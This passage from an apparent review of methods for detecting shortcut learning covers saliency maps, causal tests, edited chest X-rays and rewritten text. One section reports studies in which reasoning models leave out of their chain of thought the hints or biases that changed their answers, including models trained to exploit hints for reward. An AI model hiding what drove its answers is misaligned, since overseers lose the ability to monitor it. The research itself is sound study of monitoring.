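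Bacha and George also checked that such maps pick out pixels that matter for learning. In a separate experiment on small photographs, they kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, and took one more training step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels.

They then varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch in 17 steps from 0% to 100%, in a task with dogs, ships and cars. As the share rose, the network mistook more ships with a patch for dogs, and the maps of harmful training images concentrated more on the patch. The network still recognised dogs without a patch until almost all training dogs had one.

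The sheep example required an error to investigate, but not a test image with the shortcut, which the influence rankings in Adebayo's study needed. The network made that error because the test images lacked the square. If the test set had the same correlation as the training set, there might be few errors to investigate. The method also needs access to the training data, and Bacha and George tested it only on patches that anyone would recognise.

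### Known or unknown, visible or diffuse

Whether an explanation helps depends on what the user already knows and on whether the shortcut has a recognisable shape and location. Blur or noise across the image has neither, so even an accurate heatmap may show no clear pattern.

| Shortcut | Best-supported finding |
|---|---|
| Known and visible | TCAV can confirm it, but a heatmap needs a check against false alarms. Adding the signal to images is more direct. |
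| Known and diffuse | Heatmaps and TCAV did poorly on blur. Influential training images revealed it if the test image was blurred too. |
| Unknown and visible | Explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Tracing an error to the training data can expose a patch. |
| Unknown and diffuse | A classifier trained on known cases could detect noise. None of these studies shows that people can find such a shortcut. |

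### Does written reasoning disclose the cue?

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people can inspect it for signs that the model relied on something it shouldn't have. Here, the explanation assumption is that the text mentions whatever influenced the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a cue in the prompt. A planted cue differs from a correlation in the training data, but the reader of the explanation faces much the same problem.

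Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues also studied models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning, which is closer to a learned shortcut. These models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

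Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each question had a plain version and six versions with a hint pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation.

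Disclosure also varied with the type of hint. Models disclosed 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a professor's opinion and 35.5% of those that referred to the model's own earlier answer.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge affects the measured rate. For the professor hints, Young's main judge, another language model, found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a procedure that first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" found it in 97.3%. A model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it, much as an explanation can highlight a tag without proving that an image classifier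 uses it.

These judges knew which hint to look for, so the rates measure disclosure to an informed reader. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a blinded test. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the answers followed it. The cue was either an explicit summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. It appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

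All 15 models were less likely to say they had decided to tailor their answer when the cue was implicit, or when it came through a tool. Implicit cues were somewhat harder to read, but this did not fully explain their lower disclosure rate. At equal clarity, as rated by the models, the estimated disclosure rate was still 13 to 14 percentage points higher for explicit cues. The parallel with visible and diffuse image signals is loose, but in both cases the explanation is less informative when the cue is less distinct.

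Gema and colleagues then asked another language model to judge how much each answer had been tailored to a preference, without telling it which preference or where to look. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, this monitor scored between 0.71 and 0.73 with the full transcript. Showing it the chain of thought as well as the answer added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and an amount too small to distinguish from zero when the cue came through a tool. Most of what the monitor could detect was evidently already in the prompt and the answer.

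Such omissions also occur without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes gave different lines of reasoning to support the same answer to logically contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) look for cues that nobody specified in advance. A language model reads 30 examples from a task, such as loan applications, and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. The method then writes two versions of each application, one with more of an attribute and one with less, and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. It reports an attribute if the decision changes significantly more often in one direction than the other and the written reasoning cites the attribute as a factor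 in at most 30% of the changed cases.

In tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, the method found known influences such as gender and race, and new ones such as how formal the writing was. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion, a net difference of about 92 approvals over 2,500 applications. It mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in one and as acceptable in the other.

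This method gets its evidence of influence from editing the input, and uses the written explanation only to show what the model left out. It can still miss an attribute that the first language model does not propose. It also needs edits that change one thing at a time, and its generator sometimes produced unlikely applicants, such as a Hindu named Miguel Garcia.

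## Causal detectors: interventions, several environments and known graphs

Arcuschin and colleagues changed an applicant's religion and counted how often the loan decision changed, which measures an attribute's effect on a model. Causality-based detectors are mostly used to determine an attribute's effect on the label itself. If changing the attribute would not change the correct label, a model that relies on it has probably taken a shortcut. The training data alone often can't show whether the label would change, as with Lin and colleagues' digits.

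### One table, two processes

Suppose half the chest X-rays in a collection carry a metal tag. The label is "ill" for 90% of the tagged X-rays and 10% of the untagged ones, so tag and label agree 90% of the time. Two different processes could have produced these figures.

In the first case, the tag causes the label. A hurried annotator takes the tag as a sign of illness and labels the X-ray accordingly nine times out of ten. In the second case, the hospital is a common cause of the tag and the label. One hospital tags all its X-rays and 90% of its patients are ill, while another uses no tags and 10% of its patients are ill. The labels come from blood tests, which the tag can't affect.

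| | Annotator follows the tag | Hospital determines both |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill" among X-rays that have a tag | 90% | 90% |
| "Ill" among X-rays that have no tag | 10% | 10% |
| "Ill" if someone tags every X-ray | 90% | 50% |
| "Ill" if someone removes every tag | 10% | 50% |

The top two rows are observations of each process left alone. The bottom two are interventions, in which someone sets the tag before labelling, regardless of what the hospital would have done. In the usual notation, P(ill | tag) is 90% in both columns, but P(ill | do(tag)) is 90% in one and 50% in the other. Collecting more X-rays of the same kind would only provide more data for the top two rows.

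A counterfactual concerns a single X-ray, for example whether one tagged and labelled "ill" would have had the same label without its tag. If the hospital determines both the tag and the label, the label would have been the same. If an annotator bases the label on the tag, even the intervention rates don't determine whether it would have changed. An annotator who decides for each X-ray either to follow the tag or to contradict it would certainly have changed the label. One who judges each version afresh would have changed it with a probability of 90%, but both annotators would produce the same intervention rates. Counterfactual data are therefore harder to get than interventional data, although *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* groups the two in a single assumption.

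### Estimating what each attribute does to the label

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, start from a list of attributes whose values are known for every training example. For an attribute A and a label Y, each either 0 or 1, the causal effect is

TE = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)).

The tag's effect is 0.8 with the annotator and 0 with the two hospitals. An attribute with no effect counts as spurious. The method can sort a list of suspected attributes, but it can't find attributes that nobody has recorded.

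Whether the data determine the effect depends on how they came about, and Kumar and colleagues prove that they do in two situations. In one, whoever assigned the labels saw only the input, as when annotators judge the sentiment of a tweet. Then

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | x) P(x | do(A)), summed over the possible inputs x.

Ordinary labelled data are enough to estimate P(Y | x). Estimating the other factor requires inputs in which someone has set the attribute, such as rotated images or rewritten sentences. A hidden common cause is not a problem here, because it can influence the label only through the input.

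In the other situation, the list includes every attribute that causes the label, and no edited inputs are needed. One of the paper's datasets contains the digits 3 and 4 in red or green. Digit and colour together determine the label, while rotation only correlates with it. Comparing upright and rotated images that share the same digit and colour, such as red threes, shows that rotation has no effect on the label. Neither result applies if a hidden variable directly influences both the attribute and the label.

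Because users rarely know which situation they are in, the practical method simply predicts the label from the input and the attribute, and averages how much the prediction changes when only the attribute's recorded value changes. This takes observational data alone. Edited inputs come in afterwards, when the method trains the classifier with an extra penalty for each attribute:

(change in the classifier's output when the attribute changes in the input − estimated TE)².

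If rewriting a tweet to suggest an author of another race lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.4, and the estimated effect of race is 0, the penalty is 0.25. The survey describes the method as needing interventional data to estimate causal relationships. One of the two proofs does need such data, but in the experiments only the repair needed counterfactual inputs, not the detection.

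The table shows the estimated effects of four attributes whose effect should be zero. "Agreement" is the share of examples in which the attribute matches the variable it was made to correlate with, so 50% means no correlation.

| Dataset and attribute | 50% agreement | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial text, common cause recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Artificial text, common cause hidden | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
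| Digits, rotation | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets, author's race | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The estimates are worst when the correlation is strongest, which is also when a model is most likely to take the shortcut. More data would not help in the row with the hidden cause. The errors in the other rows probably come from a shortage of conflicting examples, since at 99% agreement the attribute and whatever it accompanies disagree in only one example in a hundred. Utility-based detectors also run short of such examples.

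Kumar and colleagues argue that rough estimates are good enough. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that a penalty weighted by 1/|TE| favours the right features if the estimated effects of the causal attributes are sufficiently larger than those of the spurious ones. Estimates of 0.9 for a causal attribute and 0.7 for a spurious one would give weights of 1.11 and 1.43, so using the spurious attribute would still be penalised more. The squared penalty is more sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the estimate for the spurious attribute is 0.70, the penalty is smallest when that attribute changes the output by 0.70, so it encourages reliance on the shortcut. Even so, their classifiers were less sensitive to the spurious attribute than ordinarily trained ones on all three kinds of data, including the text with the hidden cause.

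The paper offers no guarantee for anti-causal data, in which the label causes the input. Much medical imaging data is anti-causal because the disease changes how the scan looks.

### Testing candidate labels against a graph

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) uses a causal graph to discourage a model from relying on a specific shortcut. The graph implies that certain variables should be independent, and training enforces this. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) extends the approach to many candidate shortcuts and adds a way to identify which ones matter.

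The running example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors can diagnose from photographs of the retina. Each training photograph comes with auxiliary labels, such as the type of camera and the patient's sex and medical history. The user doesn't have to say which of these are shortcuts, but the data must fit a causal graph in which the disease and some of the auxiliary labels directly affect the image. Those labels may correlate with the disease but must neither cause it nor result from it. The image must not cause any auxiliary label. The training data must also have overlap, meaning that any combination of disease and shortcut value that would occur if the two were unrelated can also occur in training.

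The detector then runs two tests on each auxiliary label:

1. Does it still carry information about the disease once the other auxiliary labels are known? If not, the detector drops it.
2. Does the image still carry information about it once the disease and the other auxiliary labels are known? If so, the detector reports a shortcut.

High sugar intake would pass the first test because it contributes to diabetes, but it would fail the second if it changes the retina only through the disease. A better camera that happens to be used where patients are sicker would pass both.

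Statistical tests of this kind lose power when one variable is an image with thousands of pixels. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on part of the data to predict the auxiliary labels from the image, and use its predictions instead of the image in the second test.

The detector was tested on a version of Waterbirds with two planted shortcuts. The background matched the class about 75% of the time, and small black patches, imitating camera artefacts, matched it about 65% of the time. Ten more auxiliary labels affected the class but not the image. The detector identified both shortcuts in all ten runs. When it used the raw images, it found both in one run and only one in the other nine.

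Overlap is easy to achieve here because these correlations are much weaker than the 95% in the original Waterbirds. If the two shortcuts are independent within each class, both point to the wrong class in 8.75% of the images. If both correlations were 95%, that share would be 0.25%, or about three of the 1,113 waterbirds in the original training set. Zheng and Makar acknowledge that overlap may fail when there are many shortcuts and few examples.

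A second experiment used real retinal photographs and put black patches on 90% of the healthy ones and 10% of the diseased ones. On test images with the correlation reversed, the paper's model had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ordinary model 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this vastly better, but the standard error of the 0.72 was 0.026. The presence of a patch was also the only auxiliary label, so the experiment tested how well the method removes a shortcut, not how well it finds one.

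The graph excludes some labels that a hospital might well supply. For example, an auxiliary label might record bleeding in the retina, which the disease causes and the photograph shows. The label is informative about the disease, and the image gives information about the label beyond what the diagnosis gives, so the label would pass both tests. The detector would then report one of the disease's main signs as a shortcut. It can also miss shortcuts, because it never tests one that no auxiliary label records.

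The survey correctly lists this method as relying on a causal graph, though the user supplies only constraints on the graph, not every arrow. The method needs neither edited images nor several environments. Zheng and Makar object to detectors that edit the data because they consider faithful editing impossible in most cases.

### Looking for a hidden common cause

*Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) presents a test for whether an unrecorded variable, a hidden confounder, influences both a treatment and its outcome. The paper does not study classifiers, but one could apply the test to shortcuts by using the suspect feature as the treatment and the label as the outcome. A positive result would mean that at least part of the correlation between them may have a common cause, but not that any model relies on that correlation.

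No single dataset can reveal a hidden confounder in general, so they use several environments, such as hospitals. The test compares two patients, i and j, from the same hospital. Write T for treatment, Y for outcome and X for the confounders that are already known. If nothing is hidden, then

T_j is independent of Y_i, given T_i, X_i and X_j.

One patient's treatment should provide no further information about another patient's outcome. Suppose that 80% of cases are severe in half of all hospitals and 20% are severe in the other half. Doctors treat 75% of severe cases and 25% of mild ones, and severe cases end badly whether treated or not. Among treated patients, 81% have a bad outcome if another patient chosen at random from the same hospital was also treated, but only 68% do if the other patient was not. This is because the other patient's treatment is a clue to how severe the hospital's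 cases are. If severity affected only the treatment or only the outcome, the two percentages would be equal.

Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, under several assumptions, this independence fails exactly when there is a hidden confounder. All environments must share one causal graph, and the outcome must not influence the treatment. The mechanisms, meaning the rules that produce each variable from its causes, may differ between hospitals but must vary independently of one another. For example, a hospital's readiness to treat must not predict how well its patients do for reasons other than the treatment. The variables also must not be independent merely because two influences happen to cancel out.

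The procedure takes one pair of patients from each environment, so each test has only as many data points as there are environments. It repeats the test with new pairs and combines the results. In one experiment, Karlsson and Krijthe used a dataset of American twins and treated the 51 places of birth as environments. They simulated a treatment and an outcome from real characteristics such as the mother's age. Detection became more likely as the confounding grew stronger. When they adjusted for every confounder, the false alarm rate stayed at the intended 5%. But adjusting for many known confounders weakened the test, so it was worse at finding one hidden confounder out of five than one out of three.

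The test can give false alarms when the mechanisms are linked. If hospitals with sicker patients also tag more of their X-rays as a matter of policy, the test will report a hidden confounder even though tags and illness are unrelated within each hospital. This warning might still be useful to someone looking for shortcuts, because a model trained on the pooled X-rays could use the tag. The test also requires that the outcome does not influence the treatment, which may not hold for X-rays. If staff scan patients who are too ill to walk with a portable scanner that leaves a tag, illness causes the tag, and the test can again report a confounder that doesn't exist. For data without known confounders, Karlsson and Krijthe add a second condition that removes the need to know the causal direction.

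Misses can happen even with strong confounding. In a linear model with normally distributed variables, the dependence that the test looks for is a positive multiple of

γλ(B_U W_T − W_U B_T).

Here γ and λ are the hidden variable's effects on treatment and outcome. B_U and W_U are its variances between and within environments, and B_T and W_T are the same variances for the other influences on treatment. If B_U/W_U equals B_T/W_T, the expression is zero however large γ and λ are. In simulations with 1,000 environments, the detection rate fell towards zero as the two ratios approached each other.

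The survey writes that this approach assumes a well-understood causal mechanism. The paper asks for less than that, since the mechanisms can be unknown, but they do have to vary independently. The three detectors differ considerably in what they require:

| Detector | What the user supplies | Counterfactual or interventional data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Attribute values for every example | For one of the two proofs, and for the repair | The size of each attribute's effect on the label |
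| Zheng and Makar | Auxiliary labels that fit a certain kind of graph | None | Which auxiliary labels mark shortcuts |
| Karlsson and Krijthe | Many environments, known confounders, usually the causal direction | None | Whether a hidden common cause exists |

The counterfactual assumption therefore fits only one of the three, and only partly. The other two instead make assumptions about the graph or the environments, which can't be fully checked with the same data.

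### How different the environments have to be

Lin and colleagues could tell that colour was the spurious feature only because its agreement with the label differed between their two sources. A second source with the same level of agreement would not have helped. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) generalise this limit in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*

In their main model, the core features have the same relation to the label everywhere. In environment e, the spurious features equal μ_e times the label, plus noise. Diversity, γ, measures how far the spurious features' averages differ between environments among examples with the same core features. If μ_e is the same everywhere, γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the core features. Otherwise, under further conditions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

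k(d − k) / (mγ²)

for m environments and d feature dimensions, of which k are core. Multiplying by m gives the total number of examples, which depends on how different the environments are but not on how many there are. Reducing γ from 0.6 to 0.1 makes the requirement 36 times larger.

Each spurious feature's relation to the label also has to vary across environments. Comparing hospitals that differ only in how often they use tags gives no information about a colour tint that has the same relation to illness in all of them. If k of the d dimensions are core, the paper's condition for covering every direction needs at least d − k + 1 environments, which is 17 when k = 4 and d = 20. Fewer can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

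Zhou and colleagues tested this on artificial data by counting how many of the features a method selected were core. Accuracy was 20% at γ = 0.1, the same as picking 4 out of 20 features at random, and 100% at γ = 0.6. Results on familiar benchmarks are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, a method that looks for relations stable across environments had a worst-group accuracy of 74% in the low-diversity setting and 86% in the high-diversity one. But ordinary training, which ignores environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%. The high-diversity setting also had a weaker spurious correlation, which probably explains much of both gains.

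Even with sufficiently diverse environments, finding the core features may be impractical. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search would find them from a reasonable number of examples. Any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve another problem that they assume, without proof, to be hard. In their artificial experiments, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. But exhaustive search means checking 4,845 sets to choose 4 features out of 20, and about 17 trillion to choose 10 out of 100. The hardness result concerns the worst case. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which fast methods work, and they judge that Waterbirds and the coloured digits approximately meet one of them.

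For real data, Zhou and colleagues suggest calculating each feature's correlation with the label in each environment and checking how much it varies. In Lin's example, if the classes are equally common, colour's correlation would be 0.6 in one source and 0.8 in the other, while shape's would be 0.5 in both. If the correlations hardly vary, Zhou and colleagues recommend looking for more varied environments before collecting more data from similar ones.

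### Causal is not the same as relevant

All these methods substitute a causal question for the question of what the model is meant to use. In the hurried annotator example, the tag has an effect of 0.8 on the recorded label, so a perfect estimate would lead Kumar's penalty to preserve the model's reliance on the tag, even though it is irrelevant to diagnosing illness. The same could happen with the tweets. Kumar and colleagues expect race to have no effect because changing the writer's race should not change a tweet's sentiment. But if annotators judged the same sentiment more harshly in African American English, race would have a real effect on the labels, and the model would learn to reproduce it.

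Conversely, a core feature can have no causal effect on the label. Radiologists look for a shadow on the lung to recognise pneumonia, but erasing the shadow from the X-ray has no effect on the illness. A rule that treats every feature with no effect as spurious would therefore discard the shadow.

Shortcuts can also arise without a common cause. In the survey's example, A causes B and B causes C. A model can predict C from A, but the prediction becomes unreliable when someone intervenes on C. If A is irrelevant to the intended task, relying on it is a shortcut that even a perfect test for hidden confounders would not detect.

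Whether a feature is relevant also depends on the task, as with classifying birds by habitat, and sometimes the final task is still unknown when training starts. For such cases, *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) presents a method that trains on the original images and on versions with the suspected shortcuts removed, and keeps what the network learned from both.

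## Generated counterfactuals: edited X-rays and rewritten text

Despite Zheng and Makar's doubts about faithful editing, other researchers have tried to create the missing data with image generators and language models. They mostly test whether a feature affects a particular classifier's output, rather than whether it affects the label. That is easy to measure with two versions of an X-ray that differ only in, say, a pacemaker, but the second version is hard to make.

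### Taking a pacemaker out of an X-ray

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) edits chest X-rays with a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by gradually removing noise. The method, FastDiME, adds noise to an X-ray and then removes it in steps. At each step, a network that recognises pacemakers pushes the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original. From about halfway, the method also restores the original wherever the two images are nearly the same, which confines the edit to a small region. The same procedure can add a pacemaker.

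An earlier method generated a complete clean image at every step to work out how to change the image. FastDiME uses the diffusion model's running estimate of the clean image instead, and edited 1,000 photographs of faces in 46 minutes rather than 12 hours.

To test a classifier, the user compares its confidence on the two versions of each X-ray. The test X-rays don't need diagnoses, but someone must already suspect that the classifier relies on pacemakers and have labelled examples to train the network that recognises them.

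Weng and colleagues checked the measurement on classifiers whose training data they controlled. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, using training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the condition had a pacemaker. The 50% set was balanced, so a pacemaker gave no information about the condition. They did the same for collapsed lungs and chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat them. The table gives the average change in the classifier's confidence that the condition is present.

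| Condition and suspected shortcut | Patients with the condition who have the device | Size of change, ignoring direction | Change after removing the device | Change after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 75% | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 50% | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
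| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 75% | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 50% | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The effects grow with the correlation, as expected. But editing pacemakers changed even the balanced classifier's output by 0.12 on average, so the 0.15 for the 75% set is barely above the background level. Signed changes separate these two classifiers better because unrelated disturbances tend to cancel out.

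Removing a drain had little effect even on the classifier from the 100% set, although adding one raised its confidence by 0.22. Incomplete edits may partly explain this, since they changed the device-recognising network's confidence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains.

### Edits that change too much

An edit can also change more than the user asked for. Weng and colleagues warn that a generator may reproduce correlations from its own training data, so removing a pacemaker may also remove signs of disease. They try to prevent this by training the device-recognising network only on patients with the disease and by confining the edit to a small region.

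Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, describe a different side effect. Their type of editor converts an image into a noise code, changes one recorded attribute, such as the diagnosis, and generates the image again. To make the change more visible, editors often use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the attributes:

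guided prediction = prediction without attributes + ω × (prediction with attributes − prediction without attributes)

A weight ω above 1 strengthens all the attributes, including those that should stay the same. When Xia and colleagues changed whether an X-ray showed fluid around the lungs, stronger guidance also exaggerated signs of the patient's actual race and sex, making them easier for a classifier to recognise. In a mammogram, an edit meant to change breast density added circular skin markers.

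Their remedy gives one weight to the changed attribute and its consequences, and another to everything else. When they changed a patient's sex, ordinary guidance raised a classifier's AUROC for other attributes by 10.7 points, while the new method raised it by 0.6. But the user has to specify in advance which attributes should change, and the method can't separately control an attribute that nobody recorded.

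Side effects can mislead a detector, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an X-ray shows a pacemaker and a somewhat enlarged heart, with enlargement h = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One classifier ignores pacemakers, and its confidence that the heart is enlarged is 0.1 + 0.8h. Another uses them, and its confidence is 0.1 + 0.4h, plus 0.2 if there is a pacemaker.

| Version of the X-ray | h | Classifier that ignores pacemakers | Classifier that uses pacemakers |
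|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pacemaker removed, heart unchanged | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Pacemaker removed, heart shrunk | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pacemaker removed, heart enlarged | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If the edit also shrinks the heart, the classifier that ignores pacemakers loses 0.20, as much as the other classifier loses under a perfect edit, so the detector raises a false alarm. If the edit enlarges the heart, the classifier that uses pacemakers stays at 0.50 and the detector misses the shortcut. A generator could shrink the heart if it has learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts, and could enlarge it if guidance exaggerates the recorded diagnosis. Testing more patients would not help, because the error would tend to go in the same direction each time.

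### Checking the editor

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) studies a shortcut that affects the whole image. Staff usually X-ray patients standing up (the PA view) but may use the AP view for patients who have to lie down. A classifier for fluid around the lungs could learn to rely on the view. Restoring everything outside a small region would not work here, so the quality of the edit depends on the generator. The paper's method, RadCF, adapts a generator trained on one hospital's X-rays to data from elsewhere.

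Nobody has the true counterfactual X-ray to compare with, so Xing and colleagues use four indirect checks:

- **Composition:** if the user requests no change, the original image should come back.
- **Reversibility:** changing the view and then changing it back should also return the original.
- **Effectiveness:** separate classifiers should recognise the new view, and find the patient's age, sex and diagnosis unchanged.
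- **Realism:** edited images should be statistically similar to real ones.

A generator that edits poorly can still score well on some of these measures. The study also tested an older type of generator, a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE). When it edited a patient's age, its reversibility score was perfect, but its images looked on average 22.5 years away from the requested age, against 9.4 for RadCF. It had probably changed too little to leave much to undo. When the edit was to add or remove fluid, the main classifier accepted 99.1% of the HVAE's images, against 65.9% of RadCF's. But the HVAE's training had included a stage that rewarded edits accepted by similar classifiers, and its images were the least realistic of all. Six other classifiers accepted only 63% to 77% of its edits.

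Those six classifiers ranked the generators in much the same order, but they accepted from 32% to 47% of RadCF's fluid edits, depending on the classifier. A success rate from a single classifier is therefore hard to interpret.

For the shortcut test, RadCF must change the view without changing the fluid. It produced the requested view in 99.6% of cases, but a classifier's diagnosis matched the original in only 72.6%. Some of the mismatches come from the classifier's errors. But after edits to age, the diagnoses matched in 82.7% of cases, so changing the view probably also altered signs of fluid in some images or made them harder to read.

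### Measuring reliance on the view

Xing and colleagues then trained classifiers on ten datasets with increasingly strong correlations between view and fluid. In the weakest, 9.9% of AP images and 17.9% of PA images showed fluid, compared with 0.6% and 81.0% in the strongest. They measured how often a classifier's diagnosis changed when RadCF changed the view. This rate rose from 11% to 47% across the datasets, while the rate for control images that were flipped, slightly shifted or recoloured stayed flat. The classifiers' AUROC on real images was between 0.72 and 0.84, so AUROC alone would not have shown how much they relied on the view.

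A second experiment gave rates of 7% and 59% at the same two extremes. The difference is in the same direction as in the first experiment, but the exact rate varies with the training run. Adding view-changed X-rays to the training data reduced the 59% to 12%. Xing and colleagues measured this reduction with a separately adapted generator, to check that the classifier had not merely learned to ignore the quirks of one generator. But the two generators are closely related and may share some flaws.

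They write that "counterfactual inference requires strong assumptions". One is that the attributes and the rest of the image have no hidden common cause. If they do, RadCF's output still follows from its fitted model, but it may not show what that patient's X-ray would have looked like.

RadCF also treats an image as determined by its recorded attributes and a noise code for everything else. The code should contain no information about the attributes, but in one version of the generator, a simple classifier could identify the view from the code with an AUROC of 0.967 (0.5 would be ideal). Traces of the old view may therefore remain when the user changes the view.

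What counts as a side effect also depends on the causal graph. Patients with a lot of fluid are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down. Without the fluid, the same patient might have stood up. Under this causal graph, an edit that removes the fluid should sometimes change the view too. But testing whether a classifier responds to the fluid itself requires keeping the view the same.

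### Rewriting sentences

In text, a short program can check exactly whether an edit has removed a particular word. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use this in a pipeline that also proposes the shortcuts. Their main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The pipeline has five steps:

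1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as code that returns true or false, for instance depending on whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not".
2. The pipeline runs the code on 5,000 examples and keeps patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It then looks at examples in which a pattern points to the wrong label. It keeps the pattern if the classifier chooses that wrong label more often than when the pattern is absent.
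4. One language model, GPT-4o, rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer. GPT-4o tries again if either check fails.
5. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its confidence in the associated label falls significantly, and by more than 3 percentage points.

For example, suppose the premise is "The committee met on Tuesday" and the hypothesis is "The committee did not meet on Tuesday." Changing the hypothesis to "The committee skipped its Tuesday meeting" removes the word "not" but keeps the contradiction.

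The first step proposed 625 patterns, and ten remained after the statistical tests. The rewrites confirmed that BERT, an older language model trained for this task, used nine of them and the related model RoBERTa used six. Three of the shared patterns involved words that appear in both premise and hypothesis. With the overlap removed, confidence that the hypothesis followed from the premise fell by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation lowered confidence in a contradiction by 7.9 points.

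Neither model passed the test for the most strongly correlated pattern, in which the premise has a word like "always" and the hypothesis has a word like "never". Ravuru and Srivastava see this as another correlation that models ignore, like the one between dogs and clocks, but the result may just reflect a lack of examples. The pattern's average listed effect was 7.4 points, close to the figure for negation. But the pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, or roughly 20 of the 5,000 examples, so even a real effect could fail a significance test.

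### Rewrites that change the answer

Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the right answer. The other six matter because a good classifier's confidence should change when the right answer does. If 6% of rewrites change the answer and each lowers the classifier's confidence by 80 points, the average falls by 4.8 points, which is above the 3-point threshold even if the classifier uses no shortcut. Changed answers can't fully explain the 15-point effect for word overlap, since 6% of rewrites could account for at most 6 points. They are a more plausible explanation for the weakest confirmed patterns, at just under 7 points, especially if some patterns are harder to rewrite than others.

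On film reviews, the pipeline's statistical tests selected words such as "bad" and "excellent", but removing them changed the classifier's confidence by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is meant to recognise. However, the classifier may still rely on these words. A rewrite that must stay negative will probably replace "bad" with something equally negative, and a classifier that relies on sentiment words would then give the same answer.

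In a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, the pipeline confirmed all ten selected patterns as shortcuts. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which shouldn't make a comment toxic by themselves. But the largest drop in confidence, 66.8 points, came from removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so removing it may well change the right label. The drop could therefore be a correct response to a core feature.

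When a comment matched several patterns, the rewriter removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes, as noted in the paper. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, exclamatory words no longer counted as a shortcut for BERT.

### Rewriting answers for reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If the better answers tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, it may learn to reward length and formatting.

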